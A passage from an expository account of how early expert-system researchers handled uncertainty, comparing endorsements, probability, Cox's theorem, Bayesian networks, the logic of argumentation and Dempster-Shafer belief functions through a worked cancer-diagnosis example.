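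Such lists can become as long as the proofs they summarize. Cohen himself warned, in a passage that Fox quotes, that endorsements might "be too cumbersome to be useful". Cheeseman agreed that keeping track of the evidence is sensible, but objected that a probabilist can keep the same records, because a probability is always conditional on evidence. He conceded that a ranking is enough for a doctor who must pick one of several diagnoses, but a doctor who may also decline to treat needs more than a ranking, because the most probable diagnosis may still be very improbable.

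### Rules with exceptions

Doyle suspected that a low number on a rule often meant the expert knew of many exceptions but had not listed them. He replaced the number with a rule of the form "A without B gives C". The program concludes C if it has already concluded everything in A and nothing in B. For the patient, the rule might be "weight loss without dieting gives cancer". If the doctor later learns that the patient was dieting, the program withdraws the conclusion. The rule can handle undercutting, which MYCIN's modular rules could not.

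Experts find it as hard to list exceptions offhand as to think of rules, so Doyle proposed letting them correct the program case by case as it makes mistakes. He expected this to take no more work than improving a numerical system, whose designers must analyse the same mistakes.

Doyle also wanted to recover degrees of belief from the rules. When rules conflict, they may allow several sets of conclusions, and he gave each set a weight that halves with every extra statement in it. Suppose the possible sets are "no cancer", "cancer, spread" and "cancer, not spread". The first contains one statement and the others two, so their probabilities are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, which gives cancer a probability of 1/2. These figures depend on how many statements the rules produce, not on how common cancer is.

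Not all uncertainty comes from unlisted exceptions. Some patients with unexplained weight loss have cancer and others do not, and there may be no known fact that distinguishes them. Doyle admitted that he had no complete solution for such cases. He suggested, among other things, assuming the more likely outcome and correcting the assumption if it proved wrong. A program that did this would assume that a patient with a 30 per cent chance of cancer did not have it.

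### Possible, plausible and probable

Fox thought that endorsements demanded too much detail, and that an unfamiliar problem called for methods that assume less. He wrote definitions of uncertainty words as short logic programs:

- A claim is possible if nothing rules it out, meaning that no necessary condition for it fails and no incompatible claim is certain.
- It is plausible if it is possible, there is an argument for it, and no incompatible claim is more plausible.
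- It is probable if it is possible, there is evidence for it, and no incompatible claim is more probable.

He used "evidence" to mean observations, reports and associated signs, while an argument could also be an analogy or a causal model. Only conclusive evidence against a claim rules it out. For example, if the evidence favours a stomach ulcer over cancer and an endoscopy then reveals a clear ulcer, that conclusive finding replaces the earlier balance of evidence.

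A doctor can follow such definitions without any statistics. However, the definitions use the phrases "more plausible than" and "more probable than", and Fox left open how a program should make these comparisons. It might prefer direct evidence to indirect evidence, or it might compute likelihood ratios. The patient has evidence both for and against cancer, so whether cancer is "probable" depends on how the program makes the comparison. Fox had found no inconsistency in the scheme but had not proved it consistent. He and his colleagues later gave the words stricter definitions within the logic of argumentation.

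### Bets and scores

The probabilists also had several theorems that seemed to show that any sensible numerical measure of belief must be a probability. The oldest argument concerns bets. Suppose a doctor treats two of the patient's labels as degrees of belief, 0.7 for cancer and 0.4 for no cancer, and will pay for bets accordingly. The doctor buys one ticket for £7 that pays £10 if the patient has cancer, and another for £4 that pays £10 if the patient does not. Exactly one ticket wins, so the doctor has spent £11 to receive £10.

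If her degrees of belief were 0.5 and 0.3, an opponent would buy both tickets from her for £8 and collect £10. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that only betting rates that obey the laws of probability avoid a Dutch book. Henrion notes that beliefs that violate Bayes' rule also expose a person to one.

The theorem applies to prices at which someone will both buy and sell. A defender of belief functions can deny that one price must serve for both. With belief 0.5 in cancer and 0.3 in its absence, the plausibilities are 0.7 and 0.5. If the doctor buys only at her degree of belief or less, and sells only at the plausibility or more, she will demand at least £12 to sell the two tickets and cannot lose. This defence does not work for degrees of belief of 0.7 and 0.4, which no single belief function allows. Someone who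 uses endorsements offers no prices. A probabilist can fairly answer that operating on a patient is in effect a bet on the diagnosis, but the decision to operate shows only that the doctor's belief exceeds some threshold, and many different numbers would exceed it.

The British statistician Dennis Lindley preferred to judge measures of uncertainty by their accuracy. In *The Probability Approach to the Treatment of Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence*, Lindley (1987) challenged the other camps to name anything their methods did better than probability. He had proved a supporting theorem in 1982, which, according to Henrion, shows that under any reasonable scoring rule, a single-number measure of uncertainty either does worse than probability or is equivalent to it.

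One common scoring rule penalizes each stated number by the square of its distance from the truth, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. Suppose the doctor replaces 0.7 and 0.4 with 0.65 and 0.35, which sum to 1.

| Stated beliefs in cancer and no cancer | Penalty if she has cancer | Penalty if she does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.4 | 0.250 | 0.850 |
| 0.65 and 0.35 | 0.245 | 0.845 |

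The probabilities do slightly better whatever the truth is. Lindley's theorem applies only to single numbers that someone will score against the facts, so it does not apply directly to a pair of numbers such as belief and plausibility, or to a list of reasons.

### Cox's theorem

In 1946 the physicist Richard Cox derived the laws of probability without mentioning bets or scores. *A Framework for Comparing Alternative Formalisms for Plausible Reasoning* (Horvitz, Heckerman and Langlotz, 1986) introduced Cox's theorem to many AI researchers and listed seven properties of belief that the theorem assumes.

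| Property | What it requires | Who rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Claims are precise enough to be true or false | Some fuzzy logicians |
| Scalar continuity | One real number on a continuous scale represents a belief | Users of qualitative methods and belief functions |
| Completeness | Every precise claim can have a degree of belief | Users of belief functions |
| Context dependency | Belief in a claim can depend on other beliefs | None of these groups |
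| Hypothetical conditioning | Belief in "A and B" is a function of belief in A and belief in B given A | Other fuzzy logicians |
| Complementarity | Belief in "not A" is a decreasing function of belief in A | Users of belief functions |
| Consistency | Logically equivalent claims get equal belief | None of these groups |

By the theorem, some continuous rescaling turns any such measure into a probability, even if it is not one already. The main step concerns three claims, for example that the patient has cancer, that it has spread, and that it has reached the liver. A reasoner can combine the first two beliefs and then add the third, or combine the last two and then add the first. Both orders must give the same result, so the combining function must be associative, as multiplication is. By a known result, a smooth, increasing function of this kind is multiplication on some scale. This gives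 the product rule of probability, and the rule for negation then determines the rest.

Belief functions fail complementarity because belief in a claim does not determine belief in its negation. If nothing is known about a coin, belief in heads and belief in tails are both 0. If the coin is known to have two tails, belief in heads is still 0 but belief in tails is 1. Horvitz and colleagues consider completeness the deeper disagreement, because the theory of belief functions was meant to allow for claims for which the evidence supports no definite degree of belief.

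Doyle and Cohen reject using a single number for belief, because a single scale makes any two beliefs comparable. A conclusion drawn from a reliable source by a weak rule may be neither stronger nor weaker than one drawn from an unreliable source by a strong rule. Some fuzzy logicians give "A and B" the smaller of the values of A and B. Horvitz and colleagues object that this ignores how A and B are related. Probability gives the same answer only if A and B overlap as much as possible, so, as Henrion points out, the fuzzy rule does not avoid assumptions about dependence.

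### Halpern's counterexample

Accepting all seven properties is still not enough. Halpern's *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine* (2011, first presented in 1996) constructs a measure that meets Cox's conditions but that no rescaling can turn into a probability. The example has only twelve possible cases, in four groups of three labelled a, b and c. Their weights determine the conditional probabilities in the table.

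| Group | Weights of a, b, c | a, given "a or b" | "a or b", given the group | a, given the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 2, 6 | 3/5 | 5/11 | 3/11 |
| 2 | 5, 6, 8 | 5/11 | 11/19 | 5/19 |
| 3 | 3, 8, 8 | 3/11 | 11/19 | 3/19 |
| 4 | 3, 2, 14 | 3/5 | 5/19 | 3/19 |

In each row, the last value is the product of the two before it. Halpern then lowers the final 3/19 slightly and raises the belief in b to compensate. A smooth, increasing function can still produce every value in the last column from the two before it. But if some rescaling made the measure a probability, the last rescaled value in each row would have to be the product of the two before it. By group 2, 5/11 and 11/19 combine to 5/19, so combining 3/5 with 5/19 would have to give the same result as combining 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19. By group 1, 3/5 and 5/11 combine to 3/11, and by group 3, 3/11 and 11/19 combine to 3/19. In group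 4, however, 3/5 and 5/19 combine to slightly less than 3/19, so no rescaling can make the measure a probability.

Cox's argument about three claims guarantees associativity only for values that occur together in one chain of claims, each narrower than the last. In this example, 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19 never occur together in such a chain. The mathematician Jeff Paris had closed the gap in 1994 by assuming that the values in such chains come arbitrarily close to every possible triple, which requires infinitely many possible cases. According to *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability* (2015), Paris's version does not even cover the roll of a pair of fair dice.

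Paul Snow pointed out that Cox had explicitly assumed associativity for all values. Halpern's reply, *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, admits the oversight, but Halpern thinks the assumption makes the theorem less attractive. It restricts how the function treats numbers that are nobody's degree of belief, and a finite version also needs a complicated equation for negation that he finds hard to call natural. He offers two other repairs. One adds an unlimited number of irrelevant events, such as coin tosses, to the original problem. The other requires the same combining functions to work in every problem, so that many finite problems together supply the missing values. Neither allows a scale of belief with only finitely many grades, such as a short list of words.

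The counterexample weakens Cox's proof more than it weakens the case for probability. Halpern's measure differs very slightly from a probability, and he conjectures that all the exceptions are in some sense close to probabilities. Belief functions and endorsements differ from probability far more, so his result gives their defenders little support, and their case depends on rejecting one of Cox's properties.

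### Bayesian networks and the number of numbers

These theorems did not make probability easy to use. A full description of n yes-or-no claims requires a probability for every combination of answers, or 2ⁿ − 1 separate numbers. For twenty claims, that is more than a million.

Pearl (1985), in *Bayesian Networks*, started from the observation that people who are reluctant to estimate a probability will usually say without hesitation whether one fact bears on another once a third is known. A Bayesian network records these judgements as a graph. Each claim or variable is a node, and arrows run from causes to their direct effects without forming a cycle. Each node needs only its own probabilities given each possible combination of states of its direct causes.

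For the patient, write O for old age, D for dieting, C for cancer, W for weight loss and T for a normal blood test. Suppose that age affects the risk of cancer, that cancer and dieting both cause weight loss, and that cancer affects the test. The network then gives

P(O, D, C, W, T) = P(O) × P(D) × P(C | O) × P(W | C, D) × P(T | C).

The five factors require 1, 1, 2, 4 and 2 numbers, ten in total instead of 31. Twenty claims with no more than two direct causes each would require at most 80.

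The network can also handle the dieting example, which MYCIN's rules could not. In the general practice described earlier, ignoring age and the blood test, weight loss raises a patient's probability of cancer from 5 to about 30 per cent. Suppose that this holds for patients who are not dieting, and that among dieters, 90 per cent of those with cancer and 80 per cent of those without it lose weight. For a dieter, weight loss then raises the probability only to about 5.6 per cent. Learning that a patient is dieting, without knowing whether she has lost weight, leaves it at 5 per cent, because cancer and dieting are independent in this network until someone observes their common effect, weight loss. Probability can therefore represent undercutting, provided that the designer has included dieting in the network.

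Pearl's method for updating the network sends messages between neighbouring nodes, and new information reaches every node in one pass. The method works as long as at most one path connects any two nodes. If old age also made people less likely to diet, there would be two paths from age to weight loss, and messages could circulate indefinitely. Pearl's remedies included merging nodes, which becomes unwieldy beyond three or four variables, and working through each possible value of a chosen variable separately.

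The objection that probability needs too many numbers had become much weaker, but someone still had to supply the numbers that remained. When Heckerman and his colleagues expanded Pathfinder, a system for diagnosing diseases of the lymph nodes, to more than 60 diseases and 100 features, their expert would have had to assess almost ten thousand probabilities, even if the features were independent given the disease. Heckerman reduced the work by letting the expert compare diseases in pairs and group those that a feature did not distinguish. The expert still had to judge the remaining probabilities, and a network does not make such judgements more consistent from one day to the next. It also does not distinguish ignorance from a known even chance, unless its designer adds a spread or a range to the probabilities.

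The designer of a network must also decide in advance which claims matter and how they are connected. Horvitz and colleagues left this task out of their comparison because neither probability nor its rivals had a general method for it. Fox had argued for non-numerical methods because doctors and scientists meet problems whose structure they do not yet know. In *Probability Judgment in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, Shafer (1987) admitted that belief functions also need more structure than a collection of if-then rules provides. He thought the real challenge for AI was to build systems that could design probability arguments themselves.

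## The logic of argumentation, 1991 to 2003

By the start of the 1990s, Fox's group at the Imperial Cancer Research Fund had built several medical programs that listed reasons for and against each option. Fox and Parsons recall in *Arguing about beliefs and actions* that the programs showed promise but, like other expert systems of the time, lacked a rigorous theory of decision. This worried the group because medical errors can be dangerous. With Simon Ambler of Queen Mary and Westfield College and Morten Elvang-Gøransson of the University of Roskilde, the group developed the logic of argumentation (LA), a set of rules that a program can use to build arguments from a database and combine their labels.

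### Building an argument

An argument in LA has three parts, written as

(sentence : grounds : sign).

The sentence is the claim, the grounds are the facts and rules that support it, and the sign is the confidence label. The format comes from the logician Dov Gabbay's labelled deductive systems, in which every inference rule specifies what happens to the labels as well as the sentences. If f1 is the fact that the patient has lost weight and r1 is the rule that weight loss is evidence of cancer, one argument is (cancer : {f1, r1} : 0.7).

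Fox and Parsons give these rules for building arguments:

| Rule | What the program has | What it may add |
|---|---|---|
| Axiom | A triple in the database | The same triple, as an argument |
| "And" introduction | Arguments for A and for B | An argument for "A and B" with both sets of grounds |
| "And" elimination | An argument for "A and B" | Arguments for A and for B with the same grounds |
| "If" elimination | Arguments for A and for "if A then B" | An argument for B with both sets of grounds |
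| "If" introduction | An argument for B that temporarily assumes A | An argument for "if A then B" with the remaining grounds |

"If" elimination does most of the work. It is the classical rule of modus ponens with labels added. From (A : G : s) and (if A then B : H : t) it gives

(B : G ∪ H : s • t),

where G ∪ H contains everything in either set of grounds, and • is an operation that comes with the dictionary of labels. For numbers between 0 and 1, Fox and colleagues use multiplication. For the dictionary of + (support) and ++ (conclusive support), the result is ++ only if both labels are ++. In his 2003 paper, Fox takes the lower of the two labels instead, so that an argument is as strong as its weakest link. The choice matters for long chains. Ten steps with label 0.9 give 0.9 by the weakest link but only 0.35 by multiplication.

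Fox and colleagues describe the multiplied label as a lower bound on the confidence in the conclusion. This is correct for "if" elimination when the labels are probabilities. If the patient has lost weight with probability 0.8, and 70 per cent of such patients have cancer, her probability of cancer is at least 0.56, because she might also have cancer without having lost weight. The bound can fail for "and" introduction. If A and B each have a probability of 0.5 but cannot both be true, the multiplied label is 0.25 although the probability of "A and B" is 0.

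### From labels to a verdict

Fox and colleagues illustrate aggregation with a database about cells.

| Name | Statement | Label |
|---|---|---|
| c1 | Cells have limited growth | + |
| t1 | Tumour cells are cells | ++ |
| t2 | Tumour cells do not have limited growth | ++ |
| f1 | This is a tumour cell | ++ |

The program concludes from f1 and t1, with label ++, that this is a cell. Adding c1 gives an argument that the cell's growth is limited, but only with label +, because c1 is a generalization with exceptions. The program also concludes from f1 and t2, with label ++, that the cell's growth is not limited. The aggregation function returns ++ if any argument for a claim has that label, and otherwise returns the number of arguments for the claim. "Limited growth" therefore gets the verdict 1, and "not limited growth" gets ++.

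The two verdicts can coexist because the function uses only the arguments for a claim, not those for its negation. In classical logic, a contradiction like this one would prove every claim. The version of LA in the group's theorem prover uses a weaker system, minimal logic, which lacks the rule that allows this. But a contradiction in the database still provides an argument against any claim, because minimal logic treats "not A" as "A leads to a contradiction".

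The example with numbers is the patient. Fox and colleagues treat her two symptoms as independent and combine their labels by a rule that goes back to Jacob Bernoulli's *Ars Conjectandi* of 1713:

0.7 + 0.5 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.85.

MYCIN's formula for favourable evidence gave the same figure. When the blood test comes back normal, MYCIN reduces that figure, whereas LA keeps the total for cancer at 0.85 and gives "no cancer" a separate total of 0.4. Fox and colleagues suggest comparing the two totals afterwards, but the logic does not specify how. Subtracting them, as the original MYCIN did, gives 0.45, while van Melle's formula gives 0.75.

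### Constraints on aggregation

Since any dictionary can have many aggregation functions, Fox and colleagues looked for conditions that a reasonable function should meet. In these conditions, flat(X) is the overall confidence in a claim p given a set X of arguments about it, and a stands for the grounds of one more argument. The signs − and −− mean opposition and conclusive opposition.

| Constraint | In symbols | In words |
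|---|---|---|
| F1 | flat(X) ≤ flat(X ∪ {(p, a, +)}) | Another supporting argument never lowers confidence |
| F2 | flat({(p, a, ++)}) = flat(X ∪ {(p, a, ++)}) | A conclusive argument makes all the others irrelevant |
| F3 | flat(X) ≥ flat(X ∪ {(p, a, −)}) | Another opposing argument never raises confidence |
| F4 | flat({(p, a, −−)}) = flat(X ∪ {(p, a, −−)}) | A conclusive objection makes all the others irrelevant |

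F4 does not apply when X contains a conclusive argument for p, because the database then contradicts itself outright. The theorem prover meets F1 and F2 with any dictionary. It meets F3 only trivially, because opposing arguments do not change its verdicts.

A further constraint on the arguments themselves, C1, is that an argument for a claim is also an argument against its negation. Fox did not enforce C1 in his clinical systems. When doctors explained their knowledge, they tended to describe how symptoms point to diseases and did not interpret the absence of a symptom.

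### Arguments that defeat other arguments

A program can also discard defeated arguments before it aggregates the rest. In the scheme of Fox and colleagues, an objection to a claim rebuts an argument for it if the objection is strong enough. A − rebuts a +, and a −− rebuts both + and ++. An argument can also undercut another, which they call discounting, by attacking something it depends on. An attack of either kind defeats its target unless another argument defeats the attacker.

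This settles the conflict about the tumour cell. By C1, the conclusive argument that its growth is not limited is also a conclusive objection to "limited growth", so it rebuts the weaker argument. The weaker argument cannot rebut it in return, because − does not rebut ++. Only the argument for "not limited growth" remains. The generalization about cells thus works like one of Doyle's rules with exceptions, but nobody had to list tumour cells as an exception in it.

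Discounting handles the patient who had been dieting. Suppose the argument from weight loss, labelled 0.7, assumes that nothing else explains the loss. Her diet is a reason to reject that assumption, so it defeats this argument and leaves only the argument from age, labelled 0.5. If a dieter has not lost weight, the diet has no effect on the conclusion about cancer, a result that MYCIN's rules could not produce. Parsons, Fox and Coulson give a similar case from toxicology in *Argumentation and risk assessment*. There is reason to suspect a compound if it contains a chemical group that causes cancer in rats, but the reason is weaker if the mechanism needs an enzyme that humans lack.

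Rebutting works less well when neither side is conclusive. If the patient's arguments are labelled +, + and −, the blood test rebuts both arguments for cancer, and would rebut twenty of them just as easily. If C1 is in force, the arguments for cancer also rebut the blood test. The definition then allows either side to survive and defeat the other, and gives no reason to choose between these outcomes.

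### Words defined by patterns of argument

Elvang-Gøransson, Krause and Fox (2013), in *Dialectic reasoning with inconsistent information*, a paper first presented in 1993, dispensed with labels of strength altogether. They graded claims by the conflicts among the arguments, which gave stricter definitions of words such as "plausible" and "probable" than Fox had offered in 1985. Their own example consists of bare symbols, which we can read as a patient's record:

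- f1: she has lost weight (her own account)
- f2: she does not have cancer (a scan)
- f3: she is elderly
- f4: she has not lost weight (the clinic's scales)
- r1: if she has lost weight, she has cancer
- r2: if she has cancer, she needs an oncologist

The record is inconsistent, since f1 contradicts f4. Each class from "plausible" to "confirmed" adds a condition to the one before it. A claim is assigned the highest class that any of its arguments qualifies for. Fox later added "open" at the bottom of the scale.

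| Word | Condition | Example from the record |
|---|---|---|
| Open | The claim is a well-formed sentence | Any sentence |
| Supported | Some argument for it exists | She is not elderly (f1, f4) |
| Plausible | The argument's grounds are consistent | She has cancer (f1, r1) |
| Probable | No consistent argument supports its negation | She needs an oncologist (f1, r1, r2) |
| Confirmed | No consistent argument opposes any of its grounds | She is elderly (f3) |
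| Certain | It is true by logic alone | She has cancer or she does not |

This system supports "She is not elderly" only because f1 and f4 contradict each other. It uses classical logic, in which a contradiction proves every sentence, so no sentence about this patient is left undecided. Chesñevar and Simari, in *A Framework for Combining Defeasible Argumentation with Labeled Deduction*, prevent arguments from contradictory grounds by checking consistency at each step.

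Cancer is plausible, and so is its absence, because the scan provides a consistent argument against cancer. Her need for an oncologist ranks higher, as "probable", although it depends entirely on her having cancer. (Elvang-Gøransson and colleagues call the corresponding argument in their example plausible, but it meets their definition of probable.) This ranking is sound, since a consequence of cancer must have at least as high a probability as cancer itself. But "probable" means only that the record contains no argument for the opposite, and the chance that she needs an oncologist could be very small.

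The classes reflect whether arguments conflict, not how many there are or how strong they are. A claim supported only by a rumour is confirmed if nobody has contradicted it, while a claim with ten good arguments for it and one poor argument against it is only plausible. To resolve such conflicts, Elvang-Gøransson and colleagues let a user rank some facts above others. In their example, a man has stomach pain both immediately after meals, which suggests a gastric ulcer, and some time later, which suggests a duodenal ulcer. He is unlikely to have both. Without a ranking, both diagnoses are plausible and neither is probable. If the doctor ranks the immediate pain higher because it is the dominant symptom, gastric ulcer becomes the preferred diagnosis.

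However, their rule ranks one argument above another if just one of its grounds ranks above everything in the other, no matter how doubtful its remaining grounds are. This is nearly the opposite of the weakest-link rule. They described the words as an "interesting experiment" and did not offer them as an account of how English speakers use such terms.

### Can LA unify the other calculi?

Fox and colleagues proposed argumentation as a common logical form for different measures of uncertainty. In *Argumentation and decision making*, Parsons and Fox saw a strong case that argumentation unifies methods such as probability and possibility theory. In 2003 Fox described Bayes' rule as one aggregation function among many.

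The claim is plausible as a statement about format. Fox and Parsons define the same dictionary, the numbers from 0 to 1, for probabilities, possibilities and belief functions. Only the operations on the labels can therefore distinguish the three theories, and each user of LA must supply those operations. Ambler established a formal link between LA and belief functions, but no single set of rules for signs covers all the theories. C1 holds if + means a rise in probability, since the probability of the negation must then fall. Fox and Parsons note that it can fail for belief functions. For example, evidence can raise the belief in cancer from 0 to 0.7 while the belief in its absence stays at 0.

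LA also calculates the label of "A and B" from the labels of A and B alone. Horvitz and colleagues' objection to the fuzzy rule for "and" applies to LA too, because the probability of "A and B" also depends on how A and B are related.

Probability can violate even F1, the weakest of the four constraints. In an invented example, half of the patients at a clinic have a tumour that usually causes either a cough or hoarseness but rarely both. A throat infection, by contrast, often causes both.

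| Symptoms | Frequency with the tumour | Frequency without it | Probability of the tumour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cough only | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.82 |
| Hoarseness only | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.82 |
| Both | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.08 |

A doctor who knows only that a patient has a cough must allow for the patient being hoarse or not. The cough occurs in 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.5 of the patients with the tumour and 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 of those without it, so it raises the probability of the tumour from 0.5 to 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. Hoarseness alone would raise it by the same amount, so each symptom is an argument for the tumour. But learning of both symptoms lowers the probability to 0.05/0.25 = 0.2. Aggregation by Bayes' rule would violate F1 here, so Bayes' rule cannot in general be one of the functions that the theorem prover allows.

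A defender of LA could add a rule that a cough with hoarseness indicates an infection, and let that rule discount the two simple arguments. F1 then still holds, because the second symptom adds an objection as well as support. But LA would need a separate rule for each combination of findings that behaves this way, which was also the problem with repairing MYCIN.

Parsons's *Normative argumentation and qualitative probability* defines the plus sign more strictly. A rule "if A then C" gets a plus only if A makes C at least as probable as not-A does, whatever is known about the other claims that bear on C. The rule from cough to tumour fails this test, because in a hoarse patient a cough lowers the probability of a tumour from 0.82 to 0.2. Parsons proved that, with this definition, the arguments never predict the wrong direction of change, but an expert now has to consider the other rules when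 judging each one.

Parsons also requires rules to run from causes to effects, and his proof that the system finds every valid conclusion covers only that direction. Diagnosis reasons from effects to causes. Given the rule that cancer makes weight loss more likely and the fact that the patient has lost weight, the system does not build an argument for cancer, although probability theory supports one. Parsons says that extending the system to such cases is straightforward.

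### One report counted twice

Grounds are useful in LA even where the labels are ordinary numbers. Suppose that a relative reports a symptom by telephone, that the report has a reliability of 0.6, and that two different medical rules lead from the symptom to cancer, each with strength 0.8. Each argument then has the label 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. Combining them as if they were independent gives

0.48 + 0.48 − 0.48 × 0.48 = 0.73.

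But if the report is wrong, both arguments fail together. The program should first combine the two rules on the assumption that the report is true, and then multiply by its reliability once:

0.6 × (0.8 + 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.6 × 0.96 = 0.576.

The error grows with the number of arguments. The naive method would give 0.999 for ten such arguments from the same report, although the correct figure can never exceed 0.6.

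The grounds of the two arguments, {f1, r1} and {f1, r2}, show that both rely on f1, which cannot be seen from the labels 0.48 and 0.48. A program can compare the sets, find the shared item and count it once. MYCIN could not do this from the single running total it kept for each hypothesis.

The method detects shared grounds only if someone has recorded them. In Heckerman's example, three news reports are based on one telephone interview. If the database listed the reports as three separate facts, their sets of grounds would not overlap, and the program would count the interview three times.

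Fox and Parsons recognize that numerical aggregation has to take the grounds of arguments into account, but they think qualitative labels are coarse enough for a program to ignore the grounds. A program can safely do this if it returns ++ when any argument has that label and + otherwise, because repeating an argument doesn't change the result. Counting arguments still requires checking their grounds, since two arguments from the same telephone call would otherwise score 2.

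### Fox's defence of counting

Fox's group nevertheless often counted arguments in practice. His 2003 defence of this method begins with a case where nobody can say how strong the arguments are. If three independent arguments support one diagnosis, two support another and one supports a third, he considers it reasonable to rank the diagnoses in that order. He appeals to the principle of insufficient reason, or principle of indifference, which he credits to John Maynard Keynes. He applies it to arguments as well as hypotheses, so someone with no reason to think one argument stronger than another may give them all equal weight.

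He adds a practical reason. Doctors have to make decisions even though they rarely know how common a disease is in their own community or how often it causes each symptom. Estimating those figures takes time and money, and may not improve the decisions enough to be worthwhile.

Parsons shows what counting assumes in terms of probability. In his example, a lecturer has become less likely to embezzle funds and more likely to do good research, both of which make dismissal less likely. He has also become less likely to be a good tutor, which makes dismissal more likely. Counting gives two arguments against dismissal and one for it, so the risk should fall. That conclusion is correct only if

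tutoring effect ≤ embezzlement effect + research effect,

where each effect is the size of the change in the fact's probability times the difference that the fact makes to the probability of dismissal. If poor tutoring is what gets lecturers dismissed at his university, the count is wrong. Without the assumption, Parsons's system reports only that the direction of change is unknown, and it would report the same for a patient with labels +, + and −.

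Counting arguments agrees exactly with Bayes' rule in one special case, when every supporting argument multiplies the odds by the same number, every opposing argument divides them by that number, and the findings are independent of one another both in patients with the disease and in those without it. If the number is 2, two arguments for cancer and one against it double the patient's odds of having it. In a general practice where 1 patient in 20 has cancer, her probability rises from 5 to about 10 per cent. A program that only compared the number of arguments on each side would favour cancer. Fox's equal confidence in the competing hypotheses would amount to a starting probability of 50 per cent, and doctors usually know at least that cancer is rarer than that.

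The result of weighting arguments equally also depends on how the arguments are divided, just as the result of applying the principle of indifference depends on how the cases are listed. Splitting "she has lost weight" into "her clothes are loose" and "the scales show a lower figure" would add an argument for cancer. Fox's requirement that the arguments be independent rules out this split, but a program that only counts arguments cannot enforce that requirement.

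## Belief functions as the probability that an argument holds, 1989 to 2009

The logic of argumentation produced two totals for the patient, 0.85 for cancer and 0.4 against it, but had no rule for weighing them against each other. From 1989 onwards, several researchers supplied such a rule by treating each label as the probability that its argument holds. The degree of support for a claim is then the probability that the arguments that hold are enough to prove it, given that they do not contradict one another. Degrees of support calculated this way are belief functions.

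### Probabilities on assumptions

*Probabilistic Assumption-Based Reasoning* (Kohlas and Monney, 2013), first presented in 1993, begins with the example of a burglar alarm. The alarm works with probability 0.95, and with probability 0.01 there is something other than a burglar, such as an earthquake, that could set it off. Either cause sets off a working alarm, and if neither is present, the alarm stays silent. One night it sounds. If there is no other cause, there must be a burglar, because otherwise the alarm would be silent. The assumption that there is no other cause has probability 0.99, so "burglary" has a degree of support of 0.99.

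In general, each assumption has a known probability and is independent of the others. A configuration specifies which assumptions are true and which are false. Together with the known facts and rules, it may prove a claim h, prove its negation, prove neither, or lead to a contradiction. A configuration that leads to a contradiction cannot be the true one, so Kohlas and Monney discard it and rescale the probabilities of the rest. If k is the probability of a contradiction, the degree of support is

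sp(h) = [sp′(h) − k] / (1 − k),

where sp′(h) is the probability of all the configurations that prove h, including the contradictory ones, since a contradiction proves everything in classical logic.

Kohlas and Monney credit Laskey and Lehner (1989) and Provan (1990) with a similar approach, and wanted to give it firmer mathematical foundations. The earlier researchers had attached probabilities to an assumption-based truth maintenance system, a program that records which sets of assumptions prove each claim. These sets serve the same purpose as the grounds in the logic of argumentation, which Ambler formally linked to belief functions in 1992.

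In *A Logical Interpretation of Dempster-Shafer Theory, with Application to Visual Recognition*, first presented in 1989, Provan (2013) shows that calculating belief from such sets is the same problem as one engineers already knew, which is finding the probability that a network with unreliable components still has a working path from one end to the other. Each path is an argument, and several paths may share a component. For the two arguments that relied on one telephone report, this method gives the correct figure of 0.576 without special adjustment.

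Provan used the method in VICTORS, a program that looked for puppets with seven or more parts in pictures of overlapping rectangles. The original program found every possible puppet but could not rank them, and belief functions let it pick out the best. The pictures were artificial, so the results are little evidence of how well the method would recognize objects in photographs.

Twenty assumptions have more than a million configurations. Kohlas and Monney therefore search for the smallest sets of assumptions that prove a claim or produce a contradiction, and calculate the probabilities from these sets.

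### The patient and Dempster's rule

For the patient, each of her three arguments has its own assumption, which is that the argument holds. These assumptions have probabilities 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4. An argument that fails gives no evidence for or against its conclusion.

| Weight loss | Old age | Blood test | Probability | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds | Holds | Holds | 0.14 | Contradiction |
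| Holds | Fails | Holds | 0.14 | Contradiction |
| Fails | Holds | Holds | 0.06 | Contradiction |
| Holds | Holds | Fails | 0.21 | Cancer |
| Holds | Fails | Fails | 0.21 | Cancer |
| Fails | Holds | Fails | 0.09 | Cancer |
| Fails | Fails | Holds | 0.06 | No cancer |
| Fails | Fails | Fails | 0.09 | Nothing |

The contradictions have a total probability of 0.34, which leaves 0.66. Support for cancer is therefore 0.51/0.66 = 0.77, and support for its absence is 0.06/0.66 = 0.09. The remaining 0.14 is uncommitted. The logic of argumentation in effect omits the final step of removing the conflict, so its two totals are 0.85 and 0.4. Kohlas and Monney's formula gives the same support values from those totals: (0.85 − 0.34)/0.66 = 0.77 and (0.4 − 0.34)/0.66 = 0.09.

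Removing the conflict also changes the reliability of each argument. The probability that the argument from the blood test holds drops from 0.4 to 0.09, because that argument contradicts both of the others. The probability that the argument from weight loss holds drops only from 0.7 to 0.64.

Dempster's rule produces the same figures directly from the masses. For two mass functions m₁ and m₂, the combined mass of a non-empty set A is

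m(A) = [sum of m₁(X) × m₂(Y) over all X and Y whose overlap is A] / (1 − k),

where k is the sum of m₁(X) × m₂(Y) over all X and Y that do not overlap. Each part of the rule corresponds to a step in the table. Multiplying the masses assumes that the arguments hold or fail independently, the overlap is what they prove together, and dividing by 1 − k discards the contradictions.

The result depends heavily on independence. Suppose the argument from old age holds only when the argument from weight loss does. The chance that at least one holds is then 0.7 instead of 0.85, and the support for cancer falls to 0.42/0.72 = 0.58. If the two arguments never failed together, the support would be 1.

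The plausibility of cancer is 0.91 and that of its absence is 0.23. Their ratio, 4, is the likelihood ratio that Heckerman's analysis of MYCIN gave for the same labels. An argument for cancer with label x leaves "cancer" with plausibility 1 and "no cancer" with plausibility 1 − x, a ratio of 1/(1 − x), and Dempster's rule multiplies such ratios just as Bayes' rule multiplies likelihood ratios. If a doctor adds a starting probability of 5 per cent as another mass function, Dempster's rule gives cancer a probability of about 17 per cent, as Bayes' rule would. The figure of 0.77 is the support the arguments give to cancer when there is no starting probability.

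### Incompetent and dishonest sources

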